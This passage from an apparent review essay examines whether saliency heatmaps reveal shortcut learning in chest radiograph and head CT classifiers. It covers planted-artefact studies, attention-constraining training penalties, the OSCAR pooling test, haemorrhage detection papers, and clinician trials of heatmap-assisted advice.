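In *Right for the Wrong Reason*, Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) ran a similar experiment on Stanford chest radiographs, with networks that detect an enlarged heart. They planted one of three artefacts: a hospital tag in the lower left corner, bright vertical lines like those from foreign material in the X-ray machine, or a slanted obstruction across the lower part of the image. The artefact appeared in 0, 20, 50, 80 or 100% of the positive training images and in none of the negative ones. The test images had the same mix, and the AUC rose with the share of altered images to almost 1.

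Their main measure was

confounder sensitivity = artefact pixels among the top 10% of heatmap pixels / all artefact pixels

They calculated it only on images where adding or removing the artefact flipped the prediction, so that the network was certainly using the artefact. A random heatmap would score about 0.1.

The study tested five methods on a ResNet50: guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM, LIME, SHAP and Gifsplanation, which generates counterfactual images. The sixth method, Attri-Net, is a network with a built-in explanation. It produces a map for each disease, then computes the disease score from that map by logistic regression.

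SHAP was very good at finding the tag but poor at finding the lines. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the image regions that SHAP scores, because one region can cover a small tag completely, while a long thin line crosses many. In the published examples, only Attri-Net marked the lines recognisably, and it had the best balance across the three artefacts. The gradient-based methods did poorly. Guided backpropagation, which had passed Arun's randomisation test, marked the artefacts about as much whether or not the network used them.

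They recommend SHAP for checking an existing network. That is reasonable for a compact, visible artefact, but the measure requires knowing where the artefact is. It does not test whether someone who had never thought of hospital tags would notice one on the heatmap, as Adebayo's participants had to.

None of the three artefacts covers the whole image either, so success with a tag says little about diffuse cues such as scanner noise.

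### Training a network to ignore the background

Researchers can also force a network to focus on the right part of the image during training, then measure whether it does better on new patients. If heatmaps highlight the wrong areas because the network relies on shortcuts, correcting the heatmaps should also improve its performance.

Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, began with that expectation. They used masks that mark the part of each training image a network should rely on. Let m be 1 inside the mask and 0 outside, let x be the image, and let x′ be a copy with the pixels outside the mask shuffled. Their own method, ActDiff, adds a penalty to the usual loss:

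loss = classification loss + λ‖o(x′) − o(x)‖

Here o stands for the network's internal values late in the computation, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero if scrambling the background leaves those values unchanged. GradMask penalises the heatmap itself, or more exactly the gradient outside the mask:

loss = classification loss + λ‖(1 − m) ∂|y₀ − y₁|/∂x‖

where y₀ and y₁ are the raw scores for healthy and diseased. A third method, Right for the Right Reasons (RRR), also penalises gradients outside the mask but takes them from the sum of the log probabilities. The adversarial method trains a second network to tell whether the internal values came from x or x′, and trains the first network to make that impossible. As a control, the researchers trained a network on the shuffled copies alone, with no penalty. All the networks received complete images at test time.

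The researchers first tried an artificial task, in which the network had to tell whether an image contained one cross or two. During training, a box in one of the bottom corners indicated the answer, and the researchers switched the corners for the test. An ordinary network learned to rely on the box and got an AUC of 0. All the penalties moved the heatmaps away from the box, and performance also improved. But the control network also learned to use the crosses, although its heatmaps still marked the box.

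### Better heatmaps without better predictions

Next they built two confounded collections of chest radiographs. The first was for detecting an enlarged heart. In its training set, 90% of the diseased patients came from the Spanish PadChest collection and 10% from the NIH, and the test set had the reverse. A circular mask hid the edges of the image, where the two sites differ visibly.

In the second collection, the task was to detect pneumonia, and the confounder was the view, either front-to-back or back-to-front. In the training set, 90% of the pneumonia images had one view, and in the test set 90% had the other. The masks were boxes that radiologists drew around the pneumonia.

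The table gives averages over ten training runs. Overlap measures how well the mask matches the strongest part of the gradient map, cut to the same size.

| Training | AUC, site | Overlap, site | AUC, view | Overlap, view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Shuffled background only | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
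| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| RRR | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| Ordinary, no confounding | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.17 |

A network that used only the site would have an AUC of 0.9 on the training mix and 0.1 on the reversed test, by the formula for ranking patients by hospital alone. The ordinary network's AUC was 0.70, so it also used real evidence of an enlarged heart. The same arithmetic applies to the second task if the researchers divided the images without pneumonia between the views in the opposite proportion. In that case, the AUC of 0.20 suggests that the network recognised little besides the view.

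Changes in heatmap overlap did not match changes in AUC in either task. With the site confounder, ActDiff raised the overlap from 0.40 to 0.62 but the AUC only from 0.70 to 0.73, which is within the variation between training runs. Shuffling the background gave the highest AUC but slightly lower overlap than ordinary training. With the view confounder, ActDiff raised the AUC from 0.20 to 0.68, while the overlap fell a little.

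GradMask fits the original expectation better, since it improved both numbers in both tasks. Viviano and colleagues note that its AUC of 0.49 for pneumonia is no better than guessing. But the network may still have learned some real signs of pneumonia, because any remaining reliance on the view would have lowered its AUC on the reversed test.

The overlap for the site task is a crude measure because the circle marks the middle of the image, not the disease. If the circle covered 60% of the image, a random map would have an overlap of about 0.43, roughly the same as the ordinary network's.

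The gains in AUC may also be overestimates. The researchers chose the strength of each penalty on a validation set in which the confounder was already reversed, as in the test set. A developer who didn't know about the confounder wouldn't have such a validation set, and tuning on an ordinary one would tend to select whichever strength interfered least with the shortcut.

When there was no confounding to correct, constraining attention with ActDiff reduced the AUC for an enlarged heart from 0.93 to 0.63 and the AUC for pneumonia from 0.76 to 0.60. GradMask and RRR did almost no harm in that setting.

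Viviano and colleagues "now doubt the validity" of diagnosing such failures with heatmaps, though they acknowledge that their samples were small and their shifts large and deliberate. Their results are good evidence that moving a heatmap's colour into the mask does not necessarily remove the shortcut. One reason they give is that a mask does not remove confounders inside it, and the X-ray view changes how the lungs look as well as the shoulders and torso. Another is that a pattern the network learned inside the mask may also occur outside it.

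### When constraint works

Bassi, Dertkigil and Cavalli (2024), in *Improving deep neural network generalization and robustness to background bias*, had much better results with a different penalty. During training, they computed a heatmap for each image by layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the score among the pixels. They then penalised the relevance that fell outside the lungs. In simplified form,

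loss = classification loss + λ Σ |Rᵢ| over all pixels i outside the lungs

where Rᵢ is the relevance of pixel i. Another network had outlined the lungs automatically. The trained classifier, which they call ISNet, needs neither the outlines nor the heatmaps afterwards.

They planted a geometric shape in the background of each training radiograph; for example, a triangle marked COVID-19 and a circle marked other pneumonia. They tested the networks on images with the same shapes, with no shapes, and with shapes for the wrong class. DeGrave made the same kind of edit with laterality markers, but this one covers a whole test set. The table gives F1 scores averaged over three classes (normal, pneumonia and COVID-19).

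| Network | Same shapes | No shapes | Misleading shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DenseNet-121 | 0.775 | 0.434 | 0.195 |
| ISNet | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.775 |
| Lungs cut out before classification | 0.618 | 0.619 | 0.618 |
| Penalty on gradient × input | 0.542 | 0.544 | 0.417 |
| RRR | 0.464 | 0.458 | 0.426 |

ISNet's score did not change, and it was higher than the 0.546 scored by an ordinary network trained without any shapes. Bassi and colleagues attribute this difference to the COVID-19 images, which already contained background shortcuts because their classes came from different sources.

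ISNet also performed better on images from other hospitals, which had no planted shapes. For the COVID-19 task, the AUC was 0.952 for ISNet, 0.833 for a network given only the cut-out lungs and 0.808 for the ordinary network. For tuberculosis, the AUCs were 0.809, 0.667 and 0.576, respectively.

The results differ from Viviano's partly because the penalties differ. A penalty on gradients can miss a shortcut if the network has stopped responding to small changes in it. Relevance propagation accounts for contributions to the score, so a penalty based on it is less likely to miss the shortcut. According to *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks* (2024), training with relevance propagation is also more stable in very deep networks than training with gradient × input. RRR's weak results in both studies fit this explanation.

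The location of the shortcut probably matters more. Bassi's shapes lay entirely outside the lungs, in the area the penalty covers. Viviano's view confounder changed the whole chest, so a penalty on the background cannot stop a network from using the part of it inside the lungs.

The tuberculosis result suggests that ISNet also used a shortcut of this kind. Its F1 score was 0.974 on images from the training sources but 0.738 on images from elsewhere. All the training images with tuberculosis came from one database and all the healthy ones from Stanford, so any trace of the source within the lungs would have separated the two classes. The patients also differed between the two tests, so shortcuts may not explain the whole drop.

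Teixeira and colleagues had found such traces in images that showed only the lungs. With these images, the F1 score for COVID-19 fell from 0.83 on the mixed collection to 0.74 when the COVID-19 training and test images came from different databases.

For pneumothorax, a lung mask would remove the laterality marker and the word PORTABLE, but it would leave the part of a chest drain inside the chest, next to the air. Newer forms of guidance have the same limit. *Seeing Like Radiologists* trains a model with recordings of radiologists' eye movements, linking the words a radiologist spoke to the regions they were looking at. A radiologist who checks the lung edge for air will often be looking at the drain as well. The method improved results on several benchmarks, by up to 23.2% for classification without task-specific training, but it also adds the patient's history and disease labels, so the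 gain can't be credited to the eye movements alone.

*Attri-Net* (2024) is a follow-up to the network that did best in Sun's test. Its summary map for an enlarged heart had a confounder sensitivity of 0.747 for a planted tag, which fell to 0.002 after training with guidance away from the tag. This measure covers only the strongest tenth of the map, so a fainter contribution from the tag could remain.

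### Pooling heatmaps over a whole test set

Viviano's heatmaps, averaged over 500 test images, did show that the network trained with the site confounder relied more on the shoulder than the network trained without it. Achara and colleagues turned this kind of comparison into a statistical test called OSCAR.

OSCAR requires a suspected attribute, such as the patient's sex, and three networks. The first is the disease network under examination. The second is a baseline trained for the same disease on data in which the attribute and the disease are unrelated. The third predicts the attribute itself. For each test image and each network, OSCAR does the following:

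1. It computes a heatmap, by default with Grad-CAM, and divides it into regions, for example with a regular grid.
2. It averages the heatmap within each region and ranks the regions, with 1 for the most important.
3. It takes the median rank of each region over all test images, which gives one list of ranks per network.

Call the three lists T for the network under test, B for the baseline and S for the network that predicts sex. T and S may be similar simply because all networks draw on the middle of the chest. OSCAR therefore removes from both lists whatever a linear formula can predict from B, and correlates what is left. This partial correlation can also be written in terms of the ordinary correlations r between the lists:

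ρ = (r_TS − r_TB r_SB) / √[(1 − r_TB²)(1 − r_SB²)]

With invented values of r_TS = 0.8, r_TB = 0.5 and r_SB = 0.4, ρ is 0.76, so the tested network resembles the sex network more than their shared similarity to the baseline would explain. If r_TS were 0.2 and the other values stayed the same, ρ would be 0.

Achara and colleagues planted a shortcut by selecting patients instead of altering images. From the Stanford collection, they chose 10,000 training radiographs in which all but 25 of the patients with pleural effusion were women and all but 25 of those without it were men. The partial correlation was 0.90 to 0.92 for a ResNet50 and 0.76 to 0.80 for an InceptionV3, depending on how they divided the image.

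This was an easy case, since the labels for effusion and for sex agreed in 9,950 of the 10,000 images and the two networks had almost the same task. The results for milder imbalance are more informative. As the researchers raised the share of images in which the labels disagreed from 10% to 40%, the partial correlation fell towards zero and accuracy rose in the group where it was lowest. The AUC of a probe for sex on the ResNet50 barely changed, at 0.924 with the strongest imbalance and 0.909 with balanced data. OSCAR thus tracked how much the network relied on the shortcut, while the probe mostly showed that information about sex was available.

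Pooling helps because a single heatmap mixes several influences. Colour over the lower chest may come from the patient's effusion, from breast tissue or from noise in the heatmap method. Across 1,000 patients, the noise and the position of the disease vary, while a cue in a fixed place consistently raises the rank of the same regions. A move from twentieth to tenth place would go unnoticed on one radiograph but can show up in the median. The comparison with the other two networks is as important as the pooling, because without it nobody could tell which regions rank high because of the disease.

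The pattern can also indicate whether a shortcut is local or diffuse. In face photographs with a planted link between blond hair and gender, the regions behind the correlation lay mostly in the lower face. The correlation turned negative as the data became more balanced, which the researchers interpret as the network moving away from those regions. In the chest radiographs, the contributing regions were scattered and the correlation mostly faded. The researchers suggest that shadows from breast tissue contribute to this, but say they can't be sure the cue is diffuse.

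They also tried to repair the networks by giving less weight to regions linked to the shortcut and more to those linked to the disease. For the ResNet50, accuracy in the lowest-scoring group rose from 20.8% to 74.8% on the faces but only from 25.9% to 30.3% on the radiographs. For the InceptionV3, it fell slightly on the radiographs, from 34.6% to 33.4%. Reweighting regions works poorly if most of them contain the cue.

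The significance tests probably overstate the significance of the correlations. They shuffle the regions as if they were independent, but a ResNet50's Grad-CAM map has only 7 × 7 cells before software enlarges it, so neighbouring regions in a finer grid have largely the same values. This doesn't change the correlations themselves, which were stable when the researchers retrained the networks on the faces.

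OSCAR does not need a visible cue or a marked location, which is its main advantage over inspecting heatmaps by eye. But users still have to suspect the attribute, have labels for it and find enough balanced data for the baseline, and the images have to be roughly aligned. Because the ranks are medians over the whole test set, OSCAR could miss a shortcut that affects only a few patients, such as those with a chest drain in a general collection.

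## Heatmaps on head CT scans

A label for a head CT scan may apply to one slice or to the whole scan. A heatmap usually covers a single slice, even if the network combined many slices to reach its answer. Bleeding can also occur in several places, and any one of them is enough for a positive label.

### Labels for slices and labels for scans

The Radiological Society of North America released a collection of head CT scans for a competition in 2019. Burduja, Ionescu and Verga (2020), in *Accurate and Efficient Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection and Subtype Classification*, describe it as 25,272 scans from three institutions, with about 35 slices per scan. Annotators labelled five types of bleeding, which differ by location:

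- epidural, between the skull and the brain's outer membrane
- subdural, beneath that membrane
- subarachnoid, in the fluid-filled space around the brain
- intraparenchymal, within the brain tissue
- intraventricular, in the fluid chambers inside the brain

A sixth label, "any", is positive for a slice with at least one of these types. In the training set, 41% of the scans but only 14% of the slices showed bleeding.

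Labels for whole scans take less work. In *Cross-Modal Data Programming Enables Rapid Medical Machine Learning*, one annotator read the reports of 4,000 scans and gave each scan a single label. The network received 32 slices per scan, with no indication of which ones contained blood. Slice labels narrow the blood's location to a level of the head, but neither kind of label marks where it is within a slice.

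Suppose a slice contains a large bleed in the brain and a thin one under the skull. With invented numbers, the raw score is −3 if the network detects neither, and each bleed it detects adds 6. The usual loss for a positive label is then:

| Bleeds detected | Raw score | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −3 | 0.05 | 3.05 |
| One | 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Both | 9 | 0.9999 | 0.0001 |

Detecting one bleed lowers the loss by 3.0, and detecting the other as well lowers it by only another 0.05. Training on this slice therefore teaches the network very little about the second bleed. The network may learn to detect thin bleeds from slices that show nothing else, but the heatmap can still show the thin bleed only faintly here, because software scales the colours to the strongest evidence. When each label covers a whole scan, detecting bleeding in a second slice likewise lowers the loss very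 little once the network has detected it in one.

### Heatmaps for 35 disputed scans

Burduja and colleagues trained a convolutional network on single slices and added a recurrent network, which processes sequences, to combine the slices of each scan. They compared both versions with three doctors on 100 scans, 52 of which had bleeding according to the reference labels.

| | Accuracy, any bleeding | Sensitivity, subarachnoid bleeding |
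|---|---|---|
| Doctor 1 | 0.81 | 0.04 |
| Doctor 2 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| Doctor 3 | 0.96 | 0.40 |
| Slice network | 0.98 | 0.72 |
| Slice and recurrent networks | 0.97 | 0.48 |

Doctors 2 and 3 treat brain haemorrhage daily, while doctor 1 treats tumours with radiation. The slice network got only two or three more scans right than the two haemorrhage specialists, so it was not clearly more accurate than they were.

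The researchers then made Grad-CAM maps from the slice network. These maps can't show what the recurrent network contributed, although that network raised the sensitivity for bleeding on individual slices from 0.79 to 0.86 on the validation set.

They selected scans on which doctor 2 or the slice network had disagreed with at least one reference label, and kept only the slices with a disputed label. This gave 414 maps from 35 scans. The doctors rated 54% of the maps as correct, meaning the colour covered most of the bleeding and no other region. They rated 19% as partly correct. They rated the other 27% as incorrect because the bleeding was entirely outside the coloured area.

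These percentages do not apply to ordinary scans, on which the maps may well be better. They are also less certain than the number of maps suggests, because about 12 maps came from each scan and neighbouring slices look alike. Some of the incorrect maps had no right place to colour. In one published example, there was no bleeding inside the skull and the network's detection was a false alarm.

The reference labels were another problem. Doctor 2 and the network each differed from the reference on about 40 labels, and 22 of these were the same, which made Burduja and colleagues suspect the reference. When the doctors re-examined the scans, they judged at least 25 of the 600 labels to be wrong and another 5 to be disputable. That is at most about 5% of all labels, but roughly half of the 57 on which Doctor 2 or the network differed from the reference, if all the errors were among them. A researcher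 who used heatmaps to find out why the network had failed on these scans would often be looking for a network error when the reference label was wrong.

On these scans, 27% of the maps would have directed a doctor's attention to the wrong place. Burduja and colleagues consider that rate too low to be a serious concern, given how difficult the cases were, but a doctor is most likely to want a second opinion on a difficult scan.

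### Eye sockets, sinuses and scalp

The doctors noticed that on slices with subarachnoid haemorrhage, the network seemed to concentrate on the eye sockets, sinuses or nasal cavities, which are outside the space where this bleeding occurs. But they also listed subarachnoid haemorrhage among the three types that accounted for most of the correct maps. The paper doesn't give counts by type, so it is unclear how common the misplaced maps were.

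The network may have learned to use the level of the slice. Subarachnoid blood often collects at the base of the brain, and slices at that level also tend to show the eye sockets and sinuses. Alternatively, the network may have used the blood, and the map may have shown it in the wrong place. A network of this design normally reduces a slice of 256 × 256 pixels to 8 × 8 cells, each about 3 cm wide if the slice covers 24 cm. Burduja and colleagues did not test either explanation, though they could have covered the eye sockets and sinuses and compared the effect with that of a control edit.

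Some of the incorrect maps highlighted blood outside the skull. The researchers describe this as "not entirely a bad thing", because the network had at least detected blood. But the network could also be using scalp blood as a shortcut, since a blow to the head can cause bleeding both in the scalp and inside the skull. A network that relied on scalp blood could miss a burst vessel in a patient with no injury and raise a false alarm for someone with only a bruise. In the example without bleeding inside the skull, most of the colour lay outside it, which suggests a shortcut, though this is a single case.

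The maps for the "any" label were typically the worst. Burduja and colleagues attribute this to the training, which did not require the network to detect every bleed. The doctors recommended viewing the maps for all detected types together. This helps when two bleeds are of different types, but not when they are the same type. In one example, the subdural map marked a bleed at the left front of the head but not another further back on the right.

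### Marked bleeding points and similar training cases

A system that Lee, Yune and colleagues published in 2019 did better. *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (Munroe, da Silva and colleagues, 2024) reports that neuroradiologists marked the centre of each bleed with a point, and that 78% of these points overlapped the system's heatmaps.

The 78% figure is not comparable with the hit rates for chest radiographs. Here a hit means that the heatmap's coloured region includes the expert's point, so a larger region makes a hit more likely. A map that coloured the whole brain would score 100%. If the maps covered a tenth of the brain, randomly placed ones would include about 10% of the points, and 78% would be far better than chance. If they covered two thirds, 78% would be only a little better than chance. Munroe and colleagues do not report how much of the brain the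 maps covered.

They also count comparison with expert markings as a way to assess fidelity, their term for faithfulness, but the 78% measures only localisation.

Lee's system also displays similar training cases, which the post *Explainable, Radiologist Mimicking, Deep-Learning for Detection of Acute Intracranial Haemorrhage* calls a "prediction basis". An example in AuntMinnie's *New algorithm overcomes imaging AI challenges* shows, side by side, the patient's slice, its heatmap, and two slices from an atlas of training images that the model rated as similar. The review *Computational Approaches for Acute Traumatic Brain Injury Image Recognition* suggests that doctors can use such images to understand what drove a prediction.

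Unlike a heatmap, the display lets a doctor compare the retrieved slices with the patient's. If the retrieved slices show old calcium deposits and no blood, for instance, the doctor has a reason to doubt a report of bleeding. But two slices can be similar in several ways. If both show subarachnoid blood at the level of the eye sockets, the doctor can't tell whether the model matched them because of the blood or the level. Removing the blood from a copy of the patient's slice and retrieving images again would help to show which feature mattered.

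### Networks trained to outline the blood

Kuo, Häne and colleagues (2019) used much more detailed labels in *Expert-level detection of acute intracranial hemorrhage on head computed tomography*. Their 4,396 training scans had outlines of the bleeding, which two neuroradiologists verified. The loss could therefore penalise the network for each misclassified pixel, which directly trains it to mark every bleed.

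On 200 test scans, the network had an AUC of 0.991 and did better than two of four radiologists. It could detect all 25 scans with bleeding while correctly clearing 87% of the others. In cross-validation on the training scans, its outlines had an average Dice coefficient of 0.75:

Dice = 2 × area inside both outlines / (area of one outline + area of the other)

For a single pair of outlines, a Dice coefficient of 0.75 corresponds to 0.60 on the overlap measure used for chest radiographs.

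These outlines are themselves predictions and are not meant to explain another prediction. One branch of the network classifies pixels, another scores square patches of each slice, and the highest patch score becomes the score for the scan. The two branches share most of their features, but the outline does not determine the score. As in MedicalPatchNet, a patch's score can depend only on what is inside the patch, although here that includes the same area on the slices directly above and below.

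Kuo and colleagues also removed the skull and face from every image before training. The network therefore could not use the eye sockets, sinuses or scalp that appeared in Burduja's maps, except where the removal was incomplete.

They considered the scanner as a possible shortcut too. These are the numbers of scans from the two main manufacturers:

| | GE, bleeding | GE, no bleeding | Siemens, bleeding | Siemens, no bleeding |
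|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 821 | 768 | 310 | 2,497 |
| Test | 0 | 14 | 25 | 160 |

In the training set, scans from GE machines were much more likely to show bleeding. The relationship was reversed in the test set, so Kuo and colleagues conclude that recognising the manufacturer could not explain the network's performance. The formula for ranking patients by hospital alone, applied to manufacturers instead, would give an AUC of about 0.75 on the training scans and 0.46 on the test scans, which supports their conclusion.

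Only 14 test scans, all from GE scanners and without bleeding, can help to show whether the network used the manufacturer at all. A network that relied heavily on the manufacturer would rank these scans above the Siemens scans with bleeding. Pairs of one such GE scan and one such Siemens scan make up 8% of all pairs in the test. An AUC of 0.991 means that the network misranked about 0.9% of all pairs, so it ranked at least 88% of the GE-Siemens pairs correctly. This argues against heavy reliance, but a weaker influence remains possible.

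### An ensemble whose maps "confirm" its reasoning

Mousavi, Samzadeh Kermani and colleagues (2026), in *An Explainable Multi-Model Ensemble for Brain Hemorrhage Detection and Subtype Classification*, returned to slice labels. They combined three convolutional networks to assign each slice to one of the five types of bleeding or to a normal class, with an accuracy of 95.35%. They published Grad-CAM maps for selected cases of each type and wrote that the maps "confirm" that the networks rely on meaningful features "rather than spurious correlations or imaging artifacts".

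The maps cannot confirm this, because they come from selected cases and no radiologist scored them. The figure also has only one map per case, although each of the three networks would produce its own. The maps also cannot show that the ensemble used the features that distinguish the types of bleed. An epidural bleed is typically lens-shaped and a subdural one crescent-shaped, but the last feature maps of these networks normally have only 8 × 8 or 10 × 10 cells, which is too coarse to show whether the shape mattered.

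The way the researchers divided the data adds to the problem. The public collection had no patient identifiers, so they assigned individual slices at random, 85% of them to the training set. If a bleed extends over several neighbouring slices, all in the collection, the chance that at least one of a test slice's two neighbours is in the training set is 1 − 0.15² ≈ 98%. The network could then recognise the bleed because it had trained on a neighbouring slice, and the heatmap would mark it correctly, even if the network did badly on new patients.

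Mousavi and colleagues acknowledge most of this later in the paper. They warn that neighbouring slices may have inflated the results, and that plausible maps do not rule out confounders such as scanner patterns. They call for measurements of localisation, radiologists' ratings, checks of the predicted probabilities, and studies with doctors. These would be useful, but none would establish what the network relies on.

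That would require changing the images. On scans from new patients, the researchers could replace only the blood with normal-looking brain tissue and measure how far the probability of bleeding fell. As a control, they could make an edit of the same size in healthy tissue. If the probability stayed high without the blood, the network must have used something else. That could be a real effect of the bleed rather than a shortcut, since a large bleed can push the middle of the brain to one side, and that shift would remain after the edit. The researchers could also keep the blood and remove the scalp and face, or add one scanner's noise pattern to the whole slice.

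Tran, Zeevi and colleagues (2024) make a similar claim in *Uncertainty-aware deep-learning model for prediction of supratentorial hematoma expansion*. Their network predicts whether a bleed will grow, and they write that heatmaps "confirmed" that it relied mainly on the bleed and the tissue around it. But they had cropped each scan to a box centred on the bleed and given the network a mask of the bleed's position as a second input, so the maps had few other places to highlight, as with chest networks that receive only the lungs.

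Ratings by specialists do not solve this problem. In *A joint convolutional-recurrent neural network with an attention mechanism* (Alis, Alis and colleagues, 2022), neuroradiologists scored heatmaps for 2,500 slices with bleeding, without knowing which method had produced each map. On a scale from 1 to 4, two observers gave NormGrad, a variant of Grad-CAM, average scores of 3.3 and 3.1, compared with 2.1 and 1.8 for Grad-CAM. NormGrad's maps looked finer and matched the bleeding better, but the observers could not judge whether those maps were more faithful to the network.

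### Tests at other hospitals

Alis and colleagues also ran their system at a hospital that had supplied none of the development data. Its accuracy in detecting any type of bleeding was 99.4% on the validation scans and 96.0% on 452 scans at the new hospital. For subarachnoid haemorrhage, the share of positive predictions that were right fell from 92% to 44%, although this type was about equally common in both sets.

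The system wrongly reported subarachnoid haemorrhage in 56 scans, but it reported bleeding in only 12 scans that had none. If it always reported bleeding when it reported a specific type, at least 44 of the 56 scans contained another type of bleeding. A heatmap for one of these scans could look convincing because it was centred on real blood, even though the diagnosis was wrong.

Technical choices also affect results at a new hospital. *Evaluation of techniques to improve a deep learning algorithm* (2023) describes networks trained on 21,744 scans from Canada, the United States and Brazil and tested on 491 from India. Preparing the images differently and adding a recurrent network to combine slices raised the average precision on the Indian scans from 0.77 to 0.93.

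In *AI-Based Approaches for the Identification and Quantification of Traumatic Brain Injury* (2026), Pham, Logothetis and colleagues reviewed 101 studies of CT after head injury, 86 of them on haemorrhage, and found that external validation and prospective evaluation were rare.

The studies by Burduja, Kuo, Alis, Mousavi and their colleagues did not directly test for shortcuts. None altered scalp swelling, signs of surgery or scanner noise to measure the effect on a trained network. Kuo and colleagues came closest by comparing scanner manufacturers, but their test set excluded patients with a recorded earlier operation to open the skull.

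Surgeons sometimes treat bleeding by placing a drain in the brain's fluid chambers. A network could use the drain as a shortcut for detecting bleeding, as with the chest drain in pneumothorax. Alis and colleagues included scans taken after surgery and labelled their slices positive only if they showed blood in addition to the surgical changes, so their collection may contain scans with a drain and no bleeding. If so, comparing the false alarm rate on those scans with the rate on other scans without bleeding would test for this shortcut without a heatmap.

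## What heatmaps do to clinicians' decisions

A heatmap that cannot establish what a network used might still be useful if doctors reject predictions when the heatmap highlights the wrong place. Chapagai and colleagues tried an automatic version of this check, and it did not detect errors. Clinicians may do better because they also know the patient's history and what the disease looks like. Testing this requires showing them heatmaps, including in cases where the network is wrong.

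Let e be the share of cases with wrong advice, A₁ the clinicians' accuracy when the advice is correct, and A₂ their accuracy when it is wrong. Then

overall accuracy = (1 − e)A₁ + eA₂

A heatmap that exposes errors should raise A₂. One that only makes advice more persuasive would raise A₁ and lower A₂, which would look like a success in a trial that included only correct advice. Trust is a separate outcome, and increasing it is an improvement only when the advice is reliable. Researchers measure trust by asking clinicians how much they trust the advice or by observing how readily they follow it.

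### A model biased on purpose

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested heatmaps as a warning in a randomised trial published in JAMA in 2023. The 457 participants, from 13 US states, were physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat inpatients. They read vignettes about patients with acute respiratory failure, each of which included symptoms, examination results, laboratory values and a chest radiograph. For every patient, they assessed three possible causes: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

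The Hospitalist reports that the clinicians began with two vignettes without AI, to set their baseline. They then saw six with AI predictions and a last one with advice from a hypothetical colleague. Three of the six AI vignettes used a standard model, and the other three used a model the researchers had deliberately biased. *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, by Malcom and Smith, describes one such model, which gave a high probability of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or older.

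The study randomly assigned 231 clinicians to receive only the predictions and 226 to receive heatmaps as well. The biased models' heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in the patients over 80. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team considered these heatmaps obviously wrong and had expected participants to notice and stop relying on the model.

Baseline accuracy was 73.0%. The table gives the change from baseline in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

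| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With three assessments per patient, a drop of 11.3 points means about one extra mistake for every three patients. Most of the loss without heatmaps was in specificity, so clinicians mainly accepted diagnoses the patients did not have.

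Adding heatmaps to the biased predictions improved accuracy by 2.3 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so the trial doesn't rule out that heatmaps are useful as a warning. At the upper end of the interval, they would have prevented nearly two thirds of the loss in accuracy, but clinicians would still have been less accurate than they were without any AI. This was also an easy test, because the heatmaps were designed to look wrong. A heatmap that highlighted a chest drain would be much harder to recognise as a mistake.

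The estimated benefit of heatmaps was also similar for the standard model, at 1.5 points. If clinicians had used the heatmaps mainly to catch errors, we would expect a clearly larger benefit with the biased model.

The four results also give a rough estimate of how large a share of patients a model could be biased for before it lowered clinicians' accuracy overall. If a model behaves like the biased model for a share s of patients and like the standard model for the rest, it would change accuracy with heatmaps by 4.4(1 − s) − 9.1s points, which is zero when s is about 0.33. Without heatmaps, the break-even share is about 0.20. Both figures are very uncertain, but a model that helps with most patients could clearly still lower accuracy overall.

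The participants, whose median age was 34, were not radiologists and completed the vignettes online. Radiologists might recognise more quickly that colour over the bones has little to do with pneumonia.

### Boxes, typical images and arrows

An experiment led from Johns Hopkins University and published in 2024 included 132 radiologists and 88 doctors from internal and emergency medicine. Each participant examined eight chest radiographs and, after examining each one, received advice presented as coming from an AI system. The advice was designed to be correct in six cases and wrong in two.

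Some participants received the advice with a local explanation, a box around the region that had supposedly led to the diagnosis. The others received it with a global explanation, which placed the patient's radiograph beside a typical image of the same diagnosis. Three radiologists prepared all the explanations by hand, so the boxes represent what a heatmap would ideally show. The experiment didn't test how doctors respond to real heatmaps, whose colour can be diffuse or misplaced.

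| Advice | Accuracy, box | Accuracy, typical image | Seconds on advice, box | Seconds on advice, typical image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 92.8% | 85.3% | 19.0 | 22.7 |
| Wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% | 19.6 | 23.5 |

Boxes led to significantly better accuracy than typical images when the advice was correct. When the advice was wrong, the difference was not significant, but only 429 of the 1,735 readings had wrong advice, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. No participants received advice without an explanation, so the experiment did not test whether either kind of explanation was better than none.

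Whether the advice was correct had a much larger effect on accuracy. Two of the eight patients had a pneumothorax. In the combined published counts for these two, participants reached the right diagnosis in 297 of 313 readings (95%) when the advice named the pneumothorax, and in 26 of 115 (23%) when it named pneumonia instead. They had opened the radiograph before receiving the advice and could return to it afterwards.

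The researchers also measured "simple trust", roughly the degree of agreement with the advice divided by the time spent on it. Boxes produced more simple trust than typical images, whether the advice was correct or wrong, and the researchers warn that boxes could encourage overreliance. Part of this result may come from how simple trust is calculated. A box takes less time to inspect than a second radiograph, and participants with boxes spent about 16% less time on the advice, which would raise simple trust by roughly a fifth even if agreement were identical. Accuracy is a better guide to overreliance, and it did not clearly differ between the two kinds of explanation.

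The participants did not rate advice with boxes as significantly more useful, nor were they more confident in their diagnoses. Asking doctors whether an explanation helped them may therefore be a poor way to find out. The benefit may also have depended on the reader. With correct advice, non-radiologists gained from boxes only when the supposed AI displayed high confidence, and radiologists only when it displayed low confidence. The three-way comparison behind this pattern was only just significant (adjusted p = 0.04), so it needs repeating.

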